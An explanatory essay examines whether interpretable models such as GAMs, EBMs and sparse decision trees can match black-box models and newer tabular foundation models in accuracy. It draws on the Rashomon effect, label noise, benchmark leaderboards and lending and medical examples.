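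The results also varied a great deal from paper to paper. Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing, reports that differences between papers accounted for 76% to 97% of the variation in relative performance, depending on the measure of accuracy. The blog overstates the case when it concludes that the outcome depended mainly on which team ran the test, because papers also differ in subject, and Doohan and colleagues point out that the datasets within one paper may resemble each other. Still, a research team's choices probably account for some of the variation, so a single study by people with a favourite method deserves less weight.

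Competitors in the Fragile Families Challenge could not choose their data or their opponents. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The organisers gave 160 teams records on about 4,200 American families, with nearly 13,000 columns collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The organisers withheld the answers for part of the sample and scored every team on that part.

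Many of the 160 teams used complicated machine-learning methods, though some entries were simple models and the challenge did not set out to compare interpretable models with black boxes. The best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% of the variation in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a regression with four inputs that a sociologist had chosen in advance. The teams had far more columns than the Florida researchers did, so a shortage of columns can't explain why they improved on the regression so little.

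### Benchmarks on many datasets

Another way to limit selective reporting is to run many methods on many datasets under the same rules. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites early work of this kind by the statistician David Hand, published more than 15 years before, which found that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a popular public collection of datasets. This favoured simple models but did not show that they matched complex ones, and the remaining gap may be worth a lot to a lender.

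EBMs did better. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced a software package for building them, compares an EBM with XGBoost on five datasets. The EBM had the higher AUC on three, tied on one, and lost on the last by 0.975 to 0.981. Its biggest win was 0.916 to 0.87, and the other two were by 0.006 or less. Five datasets are not many, and the comparison comes from a paper that promotes EBMs.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, comparing seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. To avoid comparing poorly tuned models, they searched for good settings over 68,500 runs, an average of about 245 for each model on each dataset. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. An earlier study by the same group, summarised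 by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reached a similar conclusion with five GAMs, six other models and 12 datasets.

"No strict trade-off" means only that a more readable model doesn't always have to be less accurate. Researchers can show this by finding readable models that do as well as black boxes, but such examples don't show that any particular GAM will match the best black box on any particular dataset. Kruschel and colleagues first posted the paper in September 2024, so their results compare GAMs with the standard methods of that time and predate the most recent tabular foundation models.

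Black boxes clearly win on some benchmarks. *NODE-GAM* (2021) compares GAMs with black boxes on both smaller and larger datasets. On the smaller ones, GAMs with two-input terms did slightly better overall. Results were mixed on the six larger ones, each with more than 500,000 rows. NODE, a neural network that imitates a collection of decision trees, beat every GAM by a wide margin on two of them: Higgs, which contains simulated particle collisions, and Year, where the task is to predict a song's release year from measurements of its sound. The paper suggests that the answers in these two datasets depend on combinations of three or more inputs, which a GAM with two-input terms cannot represent. An EBM could not run on another of the six, which had 2,000 columns.

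These results don't directly contradict the parity claim, because neither task is a high-stakes decision and measurements of a song's sound are hardly meaningful columns in Rudin's sense. But they show that interpretable models don't match black boxes on all tabular data. A large table alone doesn't seem to give black boxes an advantage, since Caruana's GAM was about as accurate as boosting on data from hundreds of thousands of hospital patients. More data gives a complicated model a better chance to learn complicated patterns, but this helps only if the data contains such patterns.

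The simplest models do worse. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several methods on seven datasets using the macro F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives every class equal weight. On three of the datasets, logistic regression scored 0.476, 0.224 and 0.358, while XGBoost scored 0.942, 0.638 and 0.974. Single decision trees scored much higher than logistic regression on those three but still trailed XGBoost on all seven. The paper's own method, a neural network designed to be interpretable, trailed XGBoost on six, usually by 0.02 or less but once by 0.064.

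The comparison doesn't include a GAM, and nobody prepared the columns by hand as Rudin recommends. Even so, it shows that it is risky to take the parity claim to mean that any interpretable model, including logistic regression, will match a black box. GAMs are better candidates for data that nobody has carefully prepared.

Benchmarks also share datasets. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* uses ten, including the COMPAS data and the 14,199 pneumonia patients from Caruana's study. When GAMs do well on another set of ten or 20 datasets, some of the success may therefore come from data on which researchers already knew GAMs did well. Some of the ten datasets also provide few cases to test on. Two have fewer than 600 rows each, and the largest has 284,807 transactions, of which only about 480 (0.17%) are fraudulent.

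### Small gaps and large numbers

Most of these studies treat a difference of 0.005 or 0.01 as a tie, but it may matter to a large lender. A model that makes the right decision half a percentage point more often than another makes 5,000 more correct decisions per million applications. If each decision has a few thousand dollars at stake, the better model could be worth more than $10 million to the lender.

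The public datasets are too small to rule out a gap of this size. On 10,000 loan records, chance alone shifts a model's measured accuracy by around 0.4 percentage points. Testing two models on the same records makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a true gap of half a point could still easily go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between their model and XGBoost, which shows that any difference is probably small, but not that it is zero. Their test also doesn't show that XGBoost must be slightly better, and the interpretable model was 0.6 points ahead in it.

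The AUC can also hide important differences, because it covers every pair of cases. A hospital with ten free beds mainly needs a model to identify the ten sickest patients. One model could be worse at this and still match another's AUC by ranking healthy patients more accurately. Few of the comparisons above report how the models performed at the cutoff a decision-maker would use.

A bank with millions of past loans can use its own records to find out whether an EBM does as well as a boosted model. It can tune both equally carefully on the same prepared columns and calculate how much money the difference is worth. At a hospital that treats 300 pneumonia patients a year, a difference of half a percentage point would change only one or two decisions a year, too few for the hospital ever to measure. A single unnoticed pattern like the one for asthma could do more harm than that.

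## Why would a simple model match a complex one?

The ties in these tests could come from small datasets and weak competing models. But if they have a general cause, a lender or hospital could use it to predict whether a readable model is likely to do well on its own records. The best-developed explanation starts from two claims in Leo Breiman's essay *Statistical Modeling* (2001), that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well and that accurate models generally have to be complicated. Rudin argues that these claims conflict, because when many different models are good, some of them are probably simple.

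### Breiman's two claims

Breiman called the abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about one death. Suppose a researcher with 30 columns of data wants the best linear formula that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting formulas typically come within 1% of the lowest error, though they imply that different columns matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test cases.

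The FICO loan records show the same effect. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares several models with AUCs between 0.789 and 0.806, scrambling one column at a time to measure how much each model relied on it. Scrambling the outside risk estimate raised the loss of boosted trees by 18% and that of logistic regression by only 2%. Scrambling revolving debt raised their losses by 3% and 23%, respectively.

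Breiman's main evidence that accuracy needs complexity came from ten datasets. He compared single CART trees with random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, and the forest made fewer errors every time. Five of his results were:

| Dataset | Forest, % wrong | Single tree, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2 | 25.3 |
| Types of glass | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Breast cancer | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 3.4 | 12.4 |
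| Handwritten digits | 6.2 | 17.1 |

Rudin replies that Breiman's idea of simplicity was too narrow. Breiman meant CART trees and, it seems, linear models, in which each extra year of age must change a defendant's score by the same amount. The risk of rearrest falls with age and then levels off, and a generalized additive model (GAM) can follow that curve.

One of Breiman's own examples partly supports her. He had records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Logistic regression on all 19 columns was wrong for 17.4% of patients and a random forest for 12.3%. But logistic regression on just one column, which the forest had identified as important, was wrong for 15.7%. So about a third of the gap came from giving logistic regression too many columns, and what remained amounts to about five patients. (Breiman picked the column after seeing the forest's results on the same patients, which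 probably flatters the one-column model a little.)

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman in a published comment that he had not found accuracy and simplicity to conflict. On one dataset, his models with 27 to 36 inputs all performed equally well on test cases, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, while Rudin thinks it is the norm. A scorecard with 27 inputs is still much harder to read than a seven-line table.

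### Counting the good models

To turn Rudin's argument into mathematics, one has to say what counts as a good model and how many there are. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

F is the class of models being considered, such as all trees with up to seven levels of questions. L(f) is a model's average loss on the training data, "best" is the model with the lowest loss, and θ (theta) is the largest difference in loss that the analyst will treat as a tie. The Rashomon ratio is the size of the Rashomon set divided by the size of the whole class.

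Suppose a bank considers 2,000 rule lists, and the best gets 30% of its training cases wrong. With θ = 0.01, every list that gets at most 31% wrong is in the Rashomon set. If there are 40 of these, the ratio is 2%. When a model's weights can take any value, there are infinitely many models, so Semenova, Rudin and Parr compare volumes instead of counting. The ratio depends heavily on the choice of model class. If the bank added 2,000 useless lists, the ratio would halve, though the number of good lists would stay the same.

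### A simple model close by

The argument that a large Rashomon set contains simple models is geometric. Each point in a space represents a model from a complex class, and nearby points represent models that make similar predictions. A few of these models are also simple. The accurate models, which form the Rashomon set, occupy one region of the space, so the larger that region is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model.

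Suppose that no point in the field is more than five metres from a post. If the patch is big enough to hold a circle with a radius of five metres, the post nearest the circle's centre must be inside the circle, so at least one simple model is accurate. If four such circles fit in the patch without overlapping, at least four simple models are accurate. A patch too small to hold one of these circles might not contain a post. This is called a packing argument because the largest number of circles that fit is known as the packing number.

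The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that every good complex model has a simple model within a fixed distance. If the simple models were all clustered together, even a large set of accurate models could contain none of them. The second is that loss changes gradually from one model to its neighbours. Otherwise the accurate models could be scattered, with no region containing only accurate models.

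The argument depends mostly on the assumption about nearby simple models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr cite theorems showing that simple kinds of function can approximate complicated ones, but the approximation may need very many pieces. In one of these theorems, a function made of flat steps approximates a smooth function of several inputs. With ten inputs, halving the guaranteed error takes 1,024 times as many steps. Rudin and colleagues point out that a single tree can reproduce any boosted model exactly, but that tree may be far too deep to read. Researchers have to find out from data whether a tree with seven leaves comes close enough.

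Semenova, Rudin and Parr accept that most of their conditions are hard to verify, so they looked for indirect evidence in 38 public datasets. For each dataset, they estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling hundreds of thousands of seven-level decision trees, and ran five methods, from logistic regression and CART to boosted trees. Where the ratio was largest, the methods' training accuracies were within about five percentage points of one another, and the methods did about as well on new cases as in training. Even on these datasets, only about one tree in 10³⁹ was good. Where the ratio was small, the methods sometimes performed similarly and sometimes very differently.

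A large ratio therefore seems to indicate that simple and complex methods will perform similarly, but an analyst can conclude little from a small one. "Similarly" here means within five percentage points, which is generous, since a gap of half a point can matter to a large lender.

### Why noise favours simple models

The packing argument doesn't explain why so many models are good in the first place. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the large number of good models mostly to label noise, the randomness in an outcome that remains even when every recorded input is known.

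A complex model can be much more accurate than a simple one when there is a rule to learn, but no model can learn the random part of an outcome. Suppose that of 1,000 borrowers, half have a 30% risk of default and half have a 40% risk. A simple model that predicts "no default" for everyone will be right about 650 times. A more complex model that identifies each borrower's group will do no better, because both risks are below 50% and it will also predict "no default" for everyone. Now suppose instead that a complicated rule determines exactly which 350 people default. A model that had learned the rule would be right all 1,000 times, while the simple model would still be right only 650 times.

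The tie at 650 is slightly misleading because accuracy ignores the difference between a 30% risk and a 40% risk. Say the lender earns $3,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses $6,000 on each default. It can expect to make $300 on a borrower from the safer group and lose $600 on one from the riskier group. It would lose $150,000 by lending to everyone, but make $150,000 if it could tell the groups apart and lent only to the safer one. The AUC would show some of this difference, since it is 0.5 for the model that assigns everyone the same risk and about 0.55 for the one that separates the groups.

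Semenova and colleagues describe a path from noise to simple models in four steps.

1. **Noise makes a model's measured error less reliable.** They prove this for several kinds of noise. For example, if a model is wrong 10% of the time and chance then flips a fifth of the outcomes, it will be wrong 26% of the time. On 400 test cases, the typical chance variation in its measured error rises from 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points.
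2. **Models then do worse on new cases than in training.** With more random variation, a model is more likely to look good on the training data by luck. The paper gives an upper limit on the gap between training and new cases, and the limit grows with the variance of the loss.
3. **The analyst notices the gap and switches to simpler models.** When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out cases) led them to choose shallower trees.
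4. **In a simpler class, a larger share of the models is good.** Allowing trees one more level adds far more bad trees than good ones. The researchers prove this under certain assumptions and find the same pattern in 19 datasets, some with trees and some with linear models. The packing argument then suggests that even simpler models will also do well.

They also tested for an effect that doesn't depend on the analyst's choices. When they flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and kept the same class of trees, the number of good trees rose on average.

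The third step is the weakest, because an analyst who simplifies may still end up with a black box. A boosted model cut from 500 trees to 100 is simpler, but still too large for a person to read. The pressure to simplify also depends on the amount of data. The main term in the paper's limit shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so other things being equal, it is a tenth as large with 100 times as many cases. A bank with millions of loans has much less reason to simplify than a hospital with 1,000 patients, even if defaults are as unpredictable as deaths.

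Semenova and colleagues say that support for the link between noise and the number of good models comes mostly from experiments rather than tight proofs. Most of their results also count only right and wrong answers, and they say it isn't yet clear how to extend them to some losses that depend on how far off a prediction is. This gap matters because the two models of the 1,000 borrowers would be equally good if only right and wrong answers counted.

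Another explanation doesn't weaken as data accumulates. David Hand, who found in early comparisons that complicated models had only a small advantage, argues in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that real problems involve sources of variation that analysts usually know too little about to model. For example, if the economy changes after a lender trains its model, the change could easily erase a complicated model's small advantage, even if that advantage was real on the old records.

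### Noisy problems and the rest

Rudin divides prediction problems into two kinds. In a noisy problem, such as predicting rearrest, people with identical records can have different outcomes. In a non-noisy problem, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a chair, the input determines the answer. She says that complex neural networks dominate vision and language because these are non-noisy problems, and that they have made no progress on many noisy ones "because they can't". Recent leaderboards for tabular data cast doubt on the second claim.

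Breiman's table broadly fits her division. The forest's advantage was about one point on diabetes, and 9 to 11 points on letters and handwritten digits. But the forest also halved the errors on breast cancer, using only nine columns, so a medical table isn't necessarily noisy. Good measurements may nearly settle whether a patient's lump is cancer, while nobody can measure today whether a healthy person will fall ill next year. There is therefore less reason to expect parity for some diagnoses than for forecasts of default or rearrest. Even on breast cancer, a better-built tree than CART's might have closed some of the gap.

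Even when data isn't noisy, a complex model may not beat a simple one. Rudin and colleagues note that MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, isn't noisy, yet almost any method does well on it because the digits are easy to tell apart. "Almost any" may be a little strong, since Breiman's single tree got 17% of another set of digits wrong.

Language fits the division less neatly than vision. Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, and the preceding words rarely determine the next one. Complex networks are still far better at this than simple models. They train on enormous amounts of text, which lets them learn complicated patterns despite the randomness. So noise makes simple models competitive only when it is large relative to the amount of data and the patterns there are to find.

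Having many good models doesn't guarantee that one of them is simple, either. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that large neural networks also have many equally good solutions with different internal workings, but none of the known ones would fit on an index card. There may be a very large set of good language models with no simple model anywhere near it. Developers might still be able to pick a network from that set whose workings are easier to check, which is a more modest aim than finding a simple one.

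A post hoc explanation that imitates a black box has to predict the black box's outputs. This is a non-noisy problem, even if the real outcomes are noisy, because a black box always gives the same output for the same input. Rudin and colleagues conclude that a simple imitation will generally lose accuracy. It may therefore be easier to match a black box at predicting defaults than to describe simply what the black box does.

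### Finding the simple model

Even when an accurate simple model has been proved to exist, finding it can be impractically slow, as with the rule lists and trees described earlier. For small tables, the search is now often quick. Rudin and colleagues report that GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree for the FICO loans. The tree was about 72% accurate, roughly the same as boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network. A newer program, TreeFARMS, lists every sparse tree within the chosen margin, so a user who dislikes the best tree, perhaps because it relies on a column she distrusts, can choose another.

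For larger problems, Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several standard methods before starting a long search for a readable model. If the methods all perform about equally well, a good readable model probably exists. This is sensible advice, but it is most reliable when the methods include a simple one such as logistic regression, which may already be the model the analyst needs.

### Noise depends on the columns

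Breiman wrote that "noise" is a name for the effect of variables nobody has measured. If so, a problem can become less noisy when someone records more about each case. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, make the point precisely by dividing prediction error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

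Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people whose recorded inputs are identical. Learning error is the difference between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error, so a black box could beat a readable model on the same inputs only by having less of it.

The 1,000 borrowers show how adding a column can turn irreducible error into learning error. If the lender has no column that separates the two groups, its best prediction is a 35% risk for everyone. The expected squared error is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, all of it irreducible. If the lender adds a column that identifies the groups, the irreducible error falls to 0.225. A model that still predicts 35% for everyone has the same total error, but 0.0025 of it is now learning error, which a better model could remove.

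Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study used in the Fragile Families Challenge to find out why the best model had mispredicted some children's school grades. They identified three sources of irreducible error: events that happen after the data collection, facts that nobody recorded, and facts recorded too coarsely. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, but he reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games instead. No survey taken when he was nine could have included this. The researchers also didn't find a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

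Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test with data from the same study. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 from data collected up to age nine, training as many as 15,160 models for each outcome. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than guessing the average. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a regression on a single column was 0.01. For the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median R² was 0.35 and the median gain was 0.06. This fits the theory, which predicts a bigger gain where there is less noise. But this part of the analysis covered only about 2,100 families, so some of the unpredictability may be learning error that more data would reduce.

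Height was one of the outcomes where complex methods seemed to help most. A regression that used only one column, the child's sex, had an R² of 0.33, compared with 0.62 for the best complex procedure. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age nine to the regression, its R² also rose to 0.62. The first regression had done worse because its column was poorly chosen, and someone who knew a little about how children grow could have chosen a better one without the complex procedure. Such choices are harder when the new data consists of thousands of raw bank transactions, where a complex model might find patterns that no analyst would think to turn into a column.

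## Do the newest neural networks for tables break the match?

Most of the ties described so far were between interpretable models and boosted trees or older neural networks. Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of neural network, have since overtaken both. On a leading public leaderboard, the best of them now beat the best-known interpretable model by the equivalent of about 0.025 in AUC, whereas earlier tests usually found gaps of 0.01 or less. It is less clear whether the gap is as wide for predictions about loans, arrests and diagnoses.

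### Predicting without retraining

A bank that uses boosted trees trains a new model on its own loans. A tabular foundation model is already trained, so the bank supplies its loans as part of the input instead. The bank might enter 5,000 past applications with their outcomes, plus one new application, and the network returns a probability of default without changing its internal weights. Computer scientists call this in-context learning. A hospital could give the same network the records of 5,000 pneumonia patients and get a risk of death for the next patient.

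The network learns to do this from artificial tables. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe the process for a model they built at Bairong, a Beijing company. A program generates a random web of causes and effects, in which each variable is a random function of its causes. It turns some of the variables into columns and one into the outcome, then hides the outcome in some rows. The network predicts the hidden outcomes, the training procedure adjusts its weights to reduce the errors, and the program generates another table.

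Given a real table, the network compares the values within each column, condenses each row into a list of numbers, and compares the new row's list with the lists of rows whose outcomes are known. TabAbax, one of the smaller models of its kind, uses about 29 million weights to do this. Nobody can follow that arithmetic, so these models are black boxes even when their developers publish everything.

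### The TabArena scores

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a public leaderboard that avoids several weaknesses of earlier comparisons. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51, removing duplicates, artificial data and tables that didn't come from a real prediction task. For most models, they tested the default settings, 200 random combinations of settings, and weighted blends of those versions. They took the EBM's range of settings from its developers, so if EBMs do badly, careless tuning is unlikely to be the reason.

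The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model gains points by beating others on a dataset, and a lead of 400 points means it should win ten times for every loss. The leaderboard fixes the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000. Since Elo ignores the size of a win, the leaderboard also reports "improvability", the share of a model's error that the best model on each dataset would have avoided, averaged across datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC.

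Cheng and colleagues list the scores of 99 entries as of October 2026, four of which are shown below. The last column is only an illustration. It shows what the AUCs would be on a single dataset where the EBM scored 0.85 and each model trailed the best one by the amount it trails on average.

| Model | Elo | Improvability | Illustrative AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 0.875 |
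| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,410 | 17.1% | 0.856 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 0.850 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 33.8% | 0.820 |

The best model on that dataset would have an AUC of about 0.88, because removing 20.6% of the EBM's error of 0.15 leaves 0.119.

LightGBM's lead of 156 points means it should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, but usually by a small margin. In the illustration, the two are only 0.006 apart. The old match between GAMs and boosted trees therefore still holds fairly well. But Kumo-Tabular is now far ahead of both, with a rating that implies it would beat the EBM about 98% of the time. Logistic regression ranks last in the table, as it did in earlier tests without hand-prepared columns.

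The EBM trails LightGBM by less when the task is to choose a category (114 points, across 38 datasets) than when it is to predict a quantity (365 points, across 13). Predicting default, rearrest or diagnosis means choosing a category, so the overall score slightly understates how well the EBM does on such tasks. But the EBM also trails the foundation models on the category datasets, where Kumo-Tabular leads it by more than 600 points.

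The table also overstates the EBM's performance as an interpretable model. The EBM entry is a weighted blend of EBMs with different settings, which is harder to read than a single set of curves. The EBM scores 1,220 with one tuned setting and 1,191 with default settings, and even these entries average several EBMs trained on different parts of the data.

The foundation models' scores deserve a little suspicion, because the 51 datasets are public, developers can keep whichever design does best on them, and some pretrain on real tables that might overlap with the test data. Overlap can't explain the whole lead, because TabAbax trained only on artificial tables and still scores 1,676, well above LightGBM. Cheng and colleagues also had no obvious motive to favor Kumo-Tabular, since their own model came 11th.

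The lead is also recent. When Erickson and colleagues launched the leaderboard in 2025, foundation models were ahead mainly on small datasets, and boosted trees were still strong contenders. TabPFN-3, a foundation model from May 2026, is rated 1,626, and its successor from September is rated 1,859.

### New hospitals and later years

TabArena includes only datasets that researchers can reasonably split at random into training and test rows. A lender, however, has to use past loans to predict how future ones will turn out, and a hospital may want to use a model trained on other hospitals' patients. As noted earlier, David Hand argued that such differences between the training data and new cases can wipe out a complicated model's advantage.

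*Beyond IID* (2026) introduces a second benchmark, BeyondArena, to test this. Some of its 142 datasets reserve the latest records for testing, and some reserve whole groups, such as a country or a hospital. On two of the grouped datasets, splitting the rows at random instead considerably changed the ranking of the models.

The three foundation models in the main comparison did well on tables with up to 100,000 training rows but fell behind on larger tables and on grouped data. Their poor results on predictions about later periods were mostly due to table size, since 57% of those datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the rest. Once the researchers accounted for size, predicting later periods was not a significant handicap. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops the TabPFN models, so they had little to gain from reporting these failures.

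Newer models have partly closed the gap. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its model matches the best alternatives on grouped and future data when the table has no more than 100,000 rows. Ordinary neural networks tuned separately for each dataset still get the best results on the full set of grouped, future and large datasets. In the October 2026 scores that Cheng and colleagues report for BeyondArena, Kumo-Tabular leads LightGBM by 279 points overall. That lead implies a win on about 83% of datasets, compared with 96% on TabArena.

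None of this helps readable models much, because the methods that beat the foundation models on these datasets are also black boxes. BeyondArena's comparison has no EBM, but Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) tested one on its 98 category datasets in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*. They kept the original splits but used at most 1,600 training rows. The EBM was right 82.5% of the time, CatBoost (another boosted-tree program) 82.4%, and the foundation model TabICLv2 83.9%. So on a mixture that includes shifting data, the EBM again tied with boosted trees and came a little behind a foundation model. Results from so few training rows are weak evidence about much larger datasets, such as a bank's records of a million loans.

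### Do the gains reach noisy problems?

Rudin made her claim that complex networks can't make progress on many noisy problems in July 2025. In April 2026, she was still arguing that noise explains why accurate simple models exist in lending, healthcare and criminal justice, according to a conference report by INFORMS (2026), a society for operations research.

Noise limits every model's accuracy, but nobody knows the limit in advance. An EBM that ties with boosted trees may be close to the limit, or both may have failed to capture the same pattern. If a newer model is more accurate than both, some of what looked like noise was learnable.

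The TabArena leaderboard makes it hard to believe that the new networks gain nothing on noisy data. Kumo-Tabular won 94.6% of its dataset-by-dataset comparisons with other entries. If it had only an even chance of winning on noisy datasets, they could make up only about a tenth of TabArena. Either TabArena has very few noisy datasets or the network wins on them too, though perhaps by tiny margins.

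The main uncertainty is how large those margins are on individual datasets. The EBM's average gap of 20.6% could be about 20% everywhere, or 5% on half the datasets and 36% on the other half. BeyondArena groups its datasets by size, column type and split type, but not by noise. If the large gains are concentrated where outcomes are predictable, a weaker form of Rudin's claim would still hold.

Results for simpler models suggest that this is possible. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, compares single small trees with XGBoost. On the noisy FICO loan data, the tree was 70.5% accurate and XGBoost 71.2%. On a survey of older people's health, the tree was slightly more accurate. XGBoost was 5 points more accurate on a wine dataset and 2 points more accurate at detecting phishing websites. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues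 accept that there is still a gap between simple and complex models outside noisy domains. But XGBoost is no longer the leading model, and they don't test a foundation model on the same data.

*TabICLv2* (2026) tests the effect of noise more directly, by replacing up to half of the training labels in six low-noise datasets with random ones. TabICLv2's performance tended to fall less than that of tree-based methods. The experiment tests whether a model can still find a clear pattern in corrupted examples, which is easier than predicting an outcome that is itself partly random. A lender's model could resist bad labels and still be unable to predict which borrowers will lose their jobs.

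Even so, the result weakens one reason to expect simple models to do well. According to the account given earlier, analysts simplify because complex models fit chance patterns in noisy training data. A foundation model may be less prone to this because it doesn't adjust its weights to the new table. If so, noise would still limit what any model can achieve, but it would give analysts less reason to simplify.

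However, the program that produces Cheng and colleagues' artificial training tables discards those whose outcomes are too hard to predict, because the network learns little from them. Cheng and colleagues warn that TabAbax may therefore do worse on real data with weak patterns and a lot of noise. They say many real datasets are like this. Lending and rearrest data probably are too.

### Borrowing the network's accuracy

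Some researchers have responded by using foundation models to build something people can read. One such method, TICL³ by Eisenberg and colleagues, would work as follows for a loan applicant.

1. TabICLv2 estimates the risk of every past borrower, without seeing that borrower's own outcome.
2. The computer fits one linear formula to all of those estimates, with a penalty that pushes unimportant weights to zero.
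3. When a new application arrives, the computer finds the 400 past borrowers whose internal representations in TabICLv2 are most like hers.
4. It fits a second linear formula to whatever the first got wrong about those 400, giving the most similar ones more weight.
5. It adds the two formulas together and applies the result to her.

The applicant gets a sum. It might start from a baseline of 0.40, add 0.18 for a low outside risk estimate and 0.07 for young accounts, and add nothing for debt, which makes 0.65. Unlike a LIME or SHAP explanation, this sum is what produces her score. (The computer then clips and rescales the scores so that they form proper probabilities.)

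The method loses little accuracy. Over 386 tests on four partly overlapping collections of datasets, TICL³ was right 1.1 percentage points less often than TabICLv2. It beat CatBoost in 266 of the tests, and its average accuracy was 0.8 to 3.8 points higher than an EBM's, depending on the collection. All the tests used at most 1,600 training rows. TabICLv2 is also well behind the current leaders, with a TabArena rating of 1,561, so the 1.1-point gap doesn't measure how far TICL³ is behind Kumo-Tabular.

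But the applicant can learn much less from the sum than it seems. As Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show why the computer chose those 400 borrowers or how her own details affected the weights. Debt may have no weight in her formula and still have determined which borrowers she was compared with. If she pays off part of her debt, the computer may choose a different 400 and fit a different formula, and her score may change in a way she couldn't have predicted from the old formula. With the seven-line points table, she could work out the effect in advance.

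The hidden step also makes the model much more accurate. On ten datasets, the shared formula was 76% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the correction from similar cases. A bank could publish the shared formula, but most of the gain in accuracy would come from the correction, which changes with every applicant.

Eisenberg and colleagues also tested whether the formulas identify the right columns, using artificial data in which they knew which columns determined each outcome. They scored each method from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed and wrongly chosen columns. TICL³ averaged 0.54, the best of the interpretable methods they tried. LIME, applied afterwards to TabICLv2, averaged 0.71 and was ahead on all four tasks. They don't treat LIME as a direct competitor because its scores don't produce predictions. That distinction is fair, but a formula that produces the predictions can still be a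 poor guide to which columns determine the outcome.

KernelICL shows past cases instead of weights. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replace the last stage of a foundation model with a weighted average of past outcomes. In the simplest version, the computer picks the 20 most similar borrowers, and if 13 of them defaulted, the applicant's estimated risk is 65%. A loan officer can look up all 20 files and judge whether they resemble the applicant's. Doctors and lawyers often reason from earlier cases, so this may suit them better than a list of weights. But the network still determines how similarity is measured, so an officer who thinks the 20 files are an odd selection can't find out why it chose them.

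Miftachov and colleagues report that KernelICL performs on par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. But Eisenberg and colleagues, who have a competing method, found that the 20-neighbour version of KernelICL trailed TabICLv2 by 0.8 to 4.7 percentage points in their tests. TabICLv2 is newer than the model KernelICL builds on.

GAMformer (2024), which Miftachov and colleagues describe briefly, is the most readable of the three. It uses a foundation model to draw all the curves of a GAM in one pass. The network is opaque, but the curves it produces apply to everyone, and a doctor can inspect them and change one that looks wrong. A version of GOSDT similarly uses a boosted black box to speed up the search for a tree. The origin of a rule matters less to the people it affects than whether the rule stays fixed. However, GAMformer's output is still a sum of separate curves, so it can't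 use patterns that depend on a combination of several columns, and such patterns may account for much of the foundation models' lead.

### Black boxes for the hard cases

A lender could also use a readable model for most applicants and a black box for the rest. Multistage Defer Trees, a method from Heile and colleagues, are a short series of small decision trees. Each end point of a tree either gives a prediction or passes the case to the next tree, and cases that still have no prediction after the last tree go to a black box.

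To build a tree, the computer weighs penalties for errors, extra questions and passing cases to the black box. Suppose the black box would be wrong about 10% of a group of borrowers and the tree about 14%. If the penalty for passing a case on is 0.05, the black box's total is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, which is higher than the tree's 0.14, so the tree keeps the group. If the penalty is 0.02, the black box's total is only 0.12, and the tree passes the group on. After each tree, the computer retrains the black box with more weight on the cases still unresolved and those close to them. Training on those cases alone would be simpler, but the black box could then fit chance patterns in a small sample.

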